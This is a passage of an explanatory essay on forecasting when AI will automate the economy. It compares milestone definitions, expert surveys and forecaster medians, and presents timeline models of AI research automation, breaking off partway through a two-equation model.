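# Forecasting when AI will automate the whole economy, and revising the forecast as AI research is automated

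## What full automation means and why AI research bears on it

Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could do every human occupation better and more cheaply than people can. Forecasts of when it will come range from the next few years to the next century. They come from AI researchers answering surveys, professional forecasters, economists and executives of AI companies, among others, and not all of them define full automation the same way.

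Many of the early dates for full automation assume a feedback loop in which AI does AI research, so better AI arrives sooner and does the next round of research faster still. Anyone who takes this loop seriously has a reason to watch a few thousand researchers at a few companies more closely than the factories and offices where most people work. A new measurement of how much AI speeds up those researchers can move a forecast for the whole economy by years.

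The first step in forecasting full automation is to define the milestone. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, already met this definition. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. The definition leaves room for this disagreement because it doesn't specify how much work counts as "most" or how often a system can need human help and still count as autonomous.

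### Able, cheaper, in use

"Automation" can mean that machines can do every task, that they can do every task for less than a person costs, or that they actually do the work across the economy. A robot that mends roofs well but costs ten times a roofer's wage meets only the first definition. Even if the robot becomes cheaper than a roofer, people may still mend most roofs for years, because somebody has to build the robots, insure them and persuade householders to use them.

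The best-known survey definitions of full automation cover what machines can do and at what cost, but not whether they are used. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023, asking different groups about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including folding laundry, wiring a house and proving a publishable theorem. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation, including surgeon and truck driver. Both definitions exclude work that inherently requires a human, such as sitting on a jury, and both told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but respondents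 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116.

The survey told respondents to ignore deployment and consider only whether full automation of labour was feasible, so labour could be fully automated in the survey's sense even if everybody still had a job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, wrongly describes the survey's definition as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Elsewhere, the review correctly separates capability, deployment and the transformation of society.

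For work on a computer, there may be little difference between AI being able to do a task and AI doing it more cheaply than a person. In her predictions for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra allows an AI a computing budget about equal to what a person would be paid for the same task. She adds that the exact budget seldom matters, because usually either no realistic budget is enough or the AI does the task very cheaply. But her examples are tasks like organising a birthday party by email or making a short film. The difference may be larger for physical work, because each robot costs money to build.

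There already appears to be a gap between what AI is able to do and what it is used for. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from American jobs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that models matched industry experts on GDPval soon after its release, while the economic effects of AI stayed muted. Epoch AI's explanation is that the benchmark does not fully reflect real work. Slow adoption would produce the same pattern, but the two explanations call for different forecasts. If the benchmark is too easy, AI is not yet able to do the jobs, but if firms are slow to adopt it, it may already be able to. Adoption lag is the time between a machine being able to do a job and the economy using it for that job. If software could do all of a bookkeeper's work in 2030 and firms still employed bookkeepers to do it until 2042, the lag would be twelve years.

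Forecasts also need to distinguish cognitive work from all work. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Cotra's example is a single system that is better than Einstein at physics and better than Kissinger at statecraft. Such a system could design a sewer but have no means of digging it. Cotra therefore lists self-sufficient AI separately, meaning AI systems with enough machinery to survive and multiply if every human died. She gave TED-AI a 5% chance of existing by the end of 2026 and self-sufficient AI a 2.5% chance. HLMI and full automation of labour both include physical work, so a forecast for TED-AI covers at best part of what they require.

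### The test of removing the humans

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, proposes a firmer kind of milestone, based on how far a sector's output would fall if every person in it stopped working but the machines stayed in place.

Without people to do the work, farm output would fall by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000, because ploughs, seed drills and combine harvesters can't till and plant by themselves. Cotra estimates that without machines, yields would drop by well over 90%, since farmers would be back to medieval methods. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines make each other productive, so neither loss measures a share of the work. A large loss from removing machines therefore doesn't show that they could farm without people.

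Let $Y$ be a sector's output with humans and machines, $Y_M$ its output with machines alone, and $Y_H$ its output with humans alone. The fraction of output lost by removing the humans is $L_H = 1 - Y_M/Y$, and the fraction lost by removing the machines is $L_M = 1 - Y_H/Y$. In farming, $L_H = 1$ and $L_M$ is above 0.9. Cotra identifies three points between this state and an economy without human workers.

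| Milestone | Condition | What happens if every person stops |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | $L_H < 1$ | Machines keep some output going, however little |
| Parity | $L_M > L_H$ | Output falls by less than it would without the machines |
| Supremacy | $L_H < 0$ | Output rises |

At adequacy, AI could keep a sector running without people, but only poorly, and losing the people would still be a catastrophe. At parity, people may remain better at many important subtasks, but losing the AI would hurt the sector more than losing its staff. Chess is past supremacy, since a human partner can avoid doing harm by deferring to the computer on every move, but adds expense without winning more games.

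The three points apply to any sector. Cotra applies them to the two sectors she expects to set the pace for the rest, AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. She uses "AI production" to mean everything that goes into making and running AI, including chips, the factories that make them, the equipment in those factories, and power plants. Because AI production involves mining, electrical engineering and much other physical work, she thinks supremacy there would imply supremacy at practically any physical goal that an outside judge could check.

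In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI research had probably not reached even adequacy. She expected that if teams of AI agents replaced all the human researchers and engineers, they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She was not sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing a lot of terrible code might push the frontier forward a little over years. The test gives "automation" a clear meaning, but its weakness is that nobody is going to run it. No company would hand its research to AI when AI could only just manage it, so forecasters have to estimate the result from other evidence.

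Her earlier definition of full automation of AI R&D (research and development) uses the same test but adds a numerical threshold. AI R&D is fully automated if the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. In her predictions for 2026, she gave this a 10% chance of happening by the end of the year. She calls the 25% threshold arbitrary, and a stricter forecaster could use 5%.

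Cotra meant the threshold to describe AI somewhat beyond parity, but strictly a company could meet it without reaching parity. If a company's people could keep up 90% of its present pace without AI, and its AI could keep up 80% without people, dismissing the people would slow the company by 20%, so it would pass the 25% test. Switching off the AI would slow it by only 10%, so it would not have reached parity. In practice, a company at the frontier that could nearly do without its staff would surely slow down more if it lost its AI, and so would meet both conditions.

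The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two further milestones in its timeline model. Like parity, they are defined by comparing the loss of human workers with the loss of AI. The leading AI company has an Automated Coder (AC) when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI, even for deciding which experiments are worth running. A company could have an AC for some time before it had a SAR, because coding an experiment and coming up with the idea for it are different skills.

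### Why a definition can double a forecast

Cotra claims that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Her own guesses in Planned Obsolescence are an example. She expected AI research adequacy within a couple of years of April 2026, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year. She could therefore say that AI will automate AI research in about two, four, or five years, depending on which milestone counts as automation. None of these milestones includes AI production, which she expects later still.

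The effect is large because the dates are near. If supremacy comes three years after adequacy, choosing it as the definition lengthens a forecast from two years to five, but it would lengthen a thirty-year forecast by only a tenth. A precise definition therefore matters much more for a forecast of 2028 than for one of 2047.

Differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they agree on what the words mean. Agreeing on a milestone settles the disputes that were only about words, but people still disagree about how AI would get there from where it is now.

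### From AI research to the whole economy

The usual account of how it gets there begins in the AI companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give reasons to expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work to go. It is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, the company that automates it gains a large advantage over its rivals, and AI companies know their own work better than they know anyone else's. (The 22 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, who are well placed to see this and also have a stake in it.)

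The argument then proceeds in steps. AI raises researchers' output, which speeds up AI progress, and AI eventually takes over AI research. It then automates other cognitive work, followed by physical work, and the economy adopts the results. Measurements of uneven quality support the early steps, while the later ones rest mostly on assumption.

AI R&D automation is the share of the work of developing AI that AI systems do, with or without human direction. Writing code is one part of that work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks that make up AI R&D, each with a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

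Labour uplift is how many times more work a researcher or engineer gets done with AI than without it. A researcher who finishes in a week what used to take a month has an uplift of about 4x. Uplift may not be high even when AI writes a large share of the code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Starting from that figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents provide an uplift of more than 2x, though some of his colleagues disagree. In its review of an Anthropic risk report from February, METR (2026) considered the company's staff survey weak evidence, partly because METR's own earlier work had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers when asking people about their uplift.

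The pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities improve compared with a stated past period. At a pace of 2x, one year brings as much progress as two years did in that period. The pace rises by much less than labour uplift does, because progress also depends on hardware and on the computing researchers need to test their ideas. Forecasters often put hardware and software on a single scale called effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. A company that trains a model with twice the computation, using algorithms that get three times as much out of each unit, has raised effective compute sixfold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes a pace of about 2x from her reading of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and infers a labour uplift of perhaps 10x. She says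 the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

Forecasters commonly measure the pace of AI progress with a capabilities index or a time horizon. A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI. When Cotra made her predictions for 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the top ECI score, 154, and the frontier had been rising by 15.5 points a year. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At the time of Cotra's predictions, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate, so the model could do about half of the programming tasks that take a human expert five hours.

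A rise in the pace of AI progress is easier to detect than to explain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. An invention like that can speed up progress whether people or AI did the research. AI-attributable acceleration is only the part of the rise that comes from using AI in research. If the pace goes from 1x to 2x, and faster growth in computing would have taken it to 1.4x without any help from AI, the AI-attributable part is the other 0.6. Benchmarks measure the total rise, but separating out the AI-attributable part, which the loop depends on, requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise.

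Nobody has yet seen AI take over AI research, so the rest of the argument relies on models. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs. These AI researchers would improve the software they run on, which would let the same computers run more of them. But good ideas get harder to find, so this loop speeds up only if the gains outpace the growing difficulty. Whether they do depends on the returns to research, $r$, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

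Suppose the automated workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency and nothing else limits it. Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much new work as the one before. If $r = 1.5$, the workforce grows by a factor of $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.8, with each doubling, so each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. If $r = 0.5$, the workforce grows by a factor of only about 1.4, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last and progress slows. If $r = 1$, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

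Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. These estimates come from limited historical data and simplified models, and they assume the loop has no other bottlenecks. There is less evidence about the bottlenecks. Researchers don't yet know whether a shortage of computing for experiments would stall the loop, and there are no good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much it matters that a large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains so far are too small to set off an explosive loop, though they think newer systems are getting close. Progress could still speed up considerably before then, and one of METR's criticisms of Anthropic's February risk report was that it overlooked substantial acceleration short of full automation.

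The step from automating AI research to automating other cognitive work assumes that AI can learn that work too. Recent gains in mathematics and coding came largely from letting models make attempts and learn from quick, checkable results. AI research offers the same kind of feedback. Biology, as Chan and colleagues point out, may have to rely on feedback that is slower, noisier and more expensive, and in some professions a decade passes before anyone knows whether a decision was good. Cotra answers that the AI produced by automated research would probably learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. That might be right, but it is a prediction about systems that do not exist, so measurements of present ones cannot confirm it.

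Cotra's answer for physical work is much the same. AI that learns so quickly could learn to operate robots and run mines and chip factories, after which AI production would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machinery for it to operate. The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. Their published conversation, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, covers robots' present shortcomings and the tacit knowledge of people who do physical work. Cotra thinks AI that could sustain itself without people is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never come.

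Adoption is the last step in the chain but the easiest to observe today, because firms and workers can describe what they do now. Wilkins, in *Research Finds That AI Has Already Replaced Work*, reports a poll by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos in which one in five full-time American workers said that AI had taken over parts of their job. This is still far from automating whole occupations. *What will be left for us to work on?* uses software engineering as an example and divides the route into better models, useful products, early adoption and the reorganisation of work around the new tools. Polls can measure early adoption as it happens, but forecasters can only infer from slower technologies how long the reorganisation would take if machines could do every job.

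## Comparing the published forecasts

In the autumn of 2026, published forecasts of when AI will match human workers included 2028, 2032, 2042, 2050 and 2098, all from well-known forecasters. These dates are for different milestones, so a comparison has to start with what each forecaster was predicting. It also has to consider who the forecasters are, when they answered, whether they gave a year or a probability, and what they assumed would not go wrong in the meantime.

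The simplest way to compare the forecasts is to express each one as the probability that a given milestone arrives by a given year. A median of 2042 is already in this form, because it means a 50% chance by 2042. A forecast such as "probably this century, and if so around 2050" has to be converted arithmetically first.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed published AI researchers four times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first survey, for which the group contacted 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of these, 352 (21%) replied. The second survey, in 2022, had 738 respondents. For the third, in October 2023, the group drew researchers from six publication venues instead of two.

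AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies (10%). It analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by | Gap |
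|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round, a year earlier than Grace and colleagues.)

The HLMI dates are consistent with researchers changing their minds as the technology improved. The forecast date barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then became 13 years earlier in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years earlier after that.

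The dates for full automation of labour are harder to explain this way. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for full automation moved 26 years later, while the HLMI date stayed about the same. The full automation date has since moved 66 years earlier. It's hard to think of anything that happened between 2016 and 2022 that would delay automating the work of surgeons and truck drivers by 26 years, so a good part of this movement is probably noise. Some of the fall after 2022 could also come from the wider pool of venues, although AI Impacts kept the questions mostly the same.

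Grace and colleagues' forecasts are conditional on science continuing without disruption, so they exclude scenarios such as a great war or a worldwide ban on AI research. A forecaster who sees a 10% chance that such a disruption prevents HLMI before 2047 should therefore lower the survey's 50% probability of HLMI by that year to 45%.

The surveys also miss many of the people who work on the newest systems. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its fourth round probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which it draws its sample. If these researchers share their employers' expectations, including them would make the forecast dates earlier.

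The answers from the fourth round were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and opinion about AI had swung at least twice in between. Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode he recorded in July 2026, that he was finishing the research for a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened when the mood reversed. A new generation of coding agents caused the reversal. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy had dismissed AI agents as slop and thought they needed another decade. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. A forecast of 2042 made in December 2024 reflects none of this, and it's a mistake to compare it with a forecast from the summer of 2026 as if both came from people who had seen the same things.

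### Every task and every occupation

The two milestones are worded slightly differently. In the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire, HLMI required that unaided machines "can accomplish every task" better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour required only that "machines could be built" to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

Read literally, the definition of full automation of labour is easier to meet than that of HLMI. It only requires that somebody could build the machines, and it excludes tasks that aren't part of any job. A consistent forecaster would therefore expect full automation of labour no later than HLMI, but in all four rounds the researchers put it more than fifty years after HLMI.

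*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the group asked some participants about HLMI and others about full automation of labour, so no single researcher need have been inconsistent. But the samples are large and the gap has appeared four times in a row. The wording must be changing the answers, because it is very unlikely that the researchers who expect later dates were given the question about full automation every time by chance.

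Portfolio reports that AI Impacts, in its fourth round, could not explain the size of the gap but suggested that the definitions and the way of asking may each contribute. The word "occupation" may make people picture a surgeon with patients and a licence, and so lead them to estimate when a machine would hold the job rather than when it could do the job, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. In that case, 2098 is partly a forecast of adoption. Another possibility, compatible with the first, is that "every task" makes AI researchers picture the kind of task they see in benchmarks and overlook physical work such as plumbing, in which case the HLMI date is too early.

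In the 2023 survey, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037. The gap is ten years, compared with 69 years at the 50% level. Both groups evidently took early arrival seriously and differed mainly in how much probability they put on the distant future.

AI Impacts combines answers in a way that gives a lot of influence to the probability respondents place on distant dates. In the first round, the group's 50% date was the year in which the average of the respondents' probabilities reached 50%, which can be far from the middle respondent's own date. If three researchers give chances of 90%, 60% and 0% for 2050, the average is 50%, so the group's date is 2050, even though the middle researcher's own chance passed 50% earlier. A few people who think that no machine will ever make a good judge or nurse can delay the group's date by decades.

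### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks survey respondents about each milestone in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they give the year by which the milestone has a stated chance of being reached. In the fixed-years framing, they give the chance that it is reached by a stated year. In its 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts asked for the chance of full automation of labour within 10, 20 and 50 years.

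People are not consistent enough to reveal the same beliefs whether they are asked for a year or a probability. A researcher might say that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years and then, when asked for the chance within twenty years, write 30%. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts the forecast date by ten to fifteen years when the definition is held fixed, about as much as the HLMI date fell between 2022 and 2023. A forecaster who compares one group's years with another group's probabilities could therefore mistake the effect of framing for a change of opinion.

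Both forms produce three points per person, each pairing a year with a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that turning these points into a headline date requires fitting a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves, and that both steps involve judgement.

The choice of curve matters most for full automation of labour, because the fixed-years questions stop at 50 years and every survey date lies beyond that. The 2098 date was 74 years away for the people who gave it, and the 2164 date was 142 years away. Suppose a researcher gives a 25% chance within 50 years. If the yearly risk of the event, given that it hasn't happened yet, stays constant, the chance after $t$ years is

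$$P(t) = 1 - 0.75^{\,t/50},$$

which reaches 50% after about 120 years. If the yearly risk instead grows in proportion to the time that has passed, the chance is

$$P(t) = 1 - 0.75^{\,(t/50)^2},$$

which reaches 50% after about 78 years. Both curves pass through the researcher's 25%, yet their medians are more than forty years apart. The answers for 10 and 20 years should help to choose between them, but at 10 years the curves give 6% and 1%. Few people can tell their own 6% from their own 1% when they are guessing about the future of surgery.

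This problem is much smaller for the HLMI dates, since 2042 was only 18 years away when people answered. They therefore deserve more weight. The safest reading of the date for full automation of labour is that the average researcher gives full automation less than an even chance of happening within fifty years.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, as well as superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports their answers from April and May about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming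 this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

News reports are likely to shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", which is too early. The 2050 applies only to the futures in which AGI arrives this century, and the experts gave those futures 80% of the probability. The chance by any year $t$ before 2100 is

$$P(\text{by } t) = P(\text{before 2100}) \times P(\text{by } t \mid \text{before 2100}),$$

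so the chance by 2050 is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, or 40%.

The plain probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches $0.5/0.8$, or 62.5%. Half of the conditional probability lies between 2050 and 2100. If that half were spread evenly, the conditional probability would rise by one percentage point a year and gain the 12.5 points it still needs after 2050 by about 2062. It seems more natural for the probability to thin out as the century goes on, which would put the 50% date somewhere in the 2050s.

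The 40% is approximate because 80% and 2050 are medians across people. The median of a product may not equal the product of the medians, as an example with three hypothetical experts can show.

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

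Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the middle expert's chance of AGI by 2050 is only 25%. With other numbers, multiplying the medians could give a figure that is too low. The multiplication is exact if ranking the experts by how confident they are that AGI will come gives the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it. This seems likely to be roughly true of real experts, so 40% is a reasonable working figure. The proper method is to multiply each expert's own two numbers and then take the median.

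Even a 40% chance by 2050 is a slower forecast than the one in the AI Impacts survey, where researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042. The panel might be expected to give the earlier date, because HLMI includes all physical work and the institute's AGI does not, and because the panel answered sixteen months later, when coding agents were already in wide use. Some of the difference probably comes from the rest of the institute's definition, which requires AI to do better than about nine in ten professionals in each occupation and most of the panel to agree that it has. Reaching that agreement could take years. Otherwise the two groups disagree, and neither forecast should be treated as the single expert view.

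A panel median also hides how unsure the panel is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across the panel's forecasts in general, about half of the total variation comes from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. If each expert's uncertainty about a date has a standard deviation of ten years, and the experts' central dates also vary with a standard deviation of ten years, the overall standard deviation is $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2}$, or about 14 years. Learning which expert to trust would reduce it only to ten years.

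Murphy and colleagues add that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

### Shorter forecasts

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts, and its two best-known AI questions have much earlier medians. On 26 July 2026, the medians were August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. Metaculus resolves these questions by checking whether an AI system has a specified list of capabilities. As Sarma and colleagues note, the criteria can include robotics, but meeting them still requires much less than outperforming top professionals in every desk job. A person could therefore consistently forecast 2032 for the Metaculus question and 2050 for the question put to the institute's panel.

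A looser definition can bring the date forward to the present. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews ran in the first nine days of October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. On this definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, 46.6% thought AGI was here or at most two years away and 66% at most five, so the median forecast fell between about 2029 and 2031. More than half of the researchers also thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have held this view while also thinking that AGI was here or at most five years away.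 The sample is small, and some respondents may have answered quickly.

Individual forecasters often explain their dates, which panels seldom do in full. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His early dates come from extending the trend in time horizons. He thinks AGI could arrive even sooner if AI speeds up AI research, but he calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his model, because nobody knows what happens when there is far more research talent than computing power to support it. AGI could come later if AI cannot learn on the job, or if a computing shortage around 2028 slows progress more than he expects. He puts the remaining 25% on dates after 2045, mostly in case he is wrong about everything.

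Alexander separately gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. Adding ten years to 2034 gives 2044 as a fair first guess at when AI will be doing half of those jobs, though medians don't add exactly.

The earliest dates tend to be for AI that automates AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. The paper also cites a group of experts and superforecasters who, in August 2025, gave an 8–20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. These forecasts are hard to compare because an AI could build its successor without tripling that growth rate, and because they were made nine months apart.

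FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting tools, tried to remove these differences in *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* It charted the medians of 15 forecasters, including itself and the Metaculus community, for a single milestone, AI that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. It admits that this definition fits some of their forecasts only loosely. The chart covers 2026 to 2046 and appears to list the forecasters from earliest median to latest. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is first, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is fourth, and Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland is eighth. Metaculus is thirteenth, and Ege Erdil, a well-known defender of long timelines, is last.

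A late date on this chart would be an early one in the AI Impacts series for full automation of labour. This is partly because the chart's milestone leaves out physical work and requires only "most" of the rest. It is also because FutureSearch included only people who had published at least two precise forecasts, and those who think AGI is a lifetime away have little reason to publish one, let alone revise it.

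The chart also shows how much forecasts depend on the month they were made. During 2025, the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved their dates later, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

Sarma and colleagues see the general shift towards earlier dates as stronger evidence because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which they call independent methods. This seems to overstate their independence. Forecasters read the same benchmark results and each other's posts, and when all of them revise in the same direction within four months, they are probably reacting to the same few events. Ten such forecasters provide more evidence than one, but much less than ten independent forecasters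 would.

Even the next few years are difficult to predict. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. The acceleration could happen, for example, if AI begins to speed up AI research.

### The forecasts from slow to fast

The table below uses plain probabilities wherever the published figures allow it. The forecasts still use different milestones, and those in the slower forecasts include more physical work. For Erdil, Greenblatt and the AI Futures authors, the table gives the order of names in FutureSearch's chart, which is a better guide to their relative order than to the specific year each one forecasts.

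| Who and when | Milestone | Form and conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts, December 2024 | Full automation of labour: every occupation, physical work included | Years and probabilities combined; feasibility only | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Chance before 2100, then a year on that condition; most of the panel must agree | About 40% by 2050; 50% probably in the 2050s |
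| Ege Erdil, in FutureSearch's chart, to April 2026 | Most purely cognitive labour | Own median, fitted to a shared definition | Last of 15, on a scale ending in 2046 |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts, December 2024 | HLMI: every task, physical work included | Years and probabilities combined; feasibility only | 50% by 2042 |
| Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Years for 25%, 50% and 75%; adoption separate | 50% by 2034 |
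| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | Crowd median for a list of capabilities | October 2032 |
| Ajeya Cotra, April 2026 | AI research supremacy: research speeds up if the people leave | Rough personal guess | About 2031 |
| 103 AI researchers, Cybernews, October 2026 | AI at the level of a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | Choice among ranges of years | Middle answer about 2029–2031 |
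| Ryan Greenblatt, in FutureSearch's chart, to April 2026 | Most purely cognitive labour | Own median, fitted to a shared definition | Fourth of 15 |
| AI Futures authors, in FutureSearch's chart, to April 2026 | Most purely cognitive labour | Own medians, fitted to a shared definition | Kokotajlo first of 15, Lifland eighth |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI able to build its own successor | Probability by a stated year | 60% by the end of 2028 |
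| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Crowd median for a shorter list of capabilities | August 2028 |

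## How timeline models turn research automation into a date

AI Futures derives its dates partly from a timeline model, a set of equations that simulates AI progress until AI reaches a milestone. The date is no better than the model's inputs. But while most survey respondents never have to explain where their dates came from, anyone can change one of the model's inputs and see how far the date moves.

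Timeline models differ a good deal in detail, but the usual procedure is this:

1. Project how much computing power and how many researchers AI developers will have each year.
2. Add the work that AI does to the work that the researchers do.
3. Convert the research into better software, and multiply software efficiency by computing power to get effective compute.
4. Estimate how much research AI can do at that level of effective compute, and return to step 2 for the next period.
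5. Stop when AI crosses the threshold for the milestone, and read off the date.

### A model with two equations

The simplest of the models discussed here comes from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026 after about 15 hours of work. It has eight parameters and two equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

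$$f = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v\,(\ln CS \,-\, \ln E_{\text{half}})}}$$

The symbols are:

- $S$ is software efficiency, $C$ is computing power, and their product $CS$ is effective compute.
- $L$ is the amount of human research labour.
- $f$ is the share of AI R&D tasks that AI has automated.
- $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set how strongly research output responds to more labour and more computing power.
- $\beta$ sets how quickly further software improvements get harder to find.
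- $E_{\text{half}}$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks.
- $v$ sets how quickly gains in effective compute turn into more automation.

The first equation gives how fast software improves. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) traces equations of this type to a 1995 theory of economic growth, in which researchers duplicate some of each other's work and new ideas get harder to find. The division by $1-f$ is new here. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so if AI does half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. At 75% automation, each gets four times as many, and at 99%, a hundred times as many.

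The second equation makes automation follow an S-curve. It is easier to work with in terms of the ratio of automated to remaining tasks:

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{CS}{E_{\text{half}}}\right)^{v}$$

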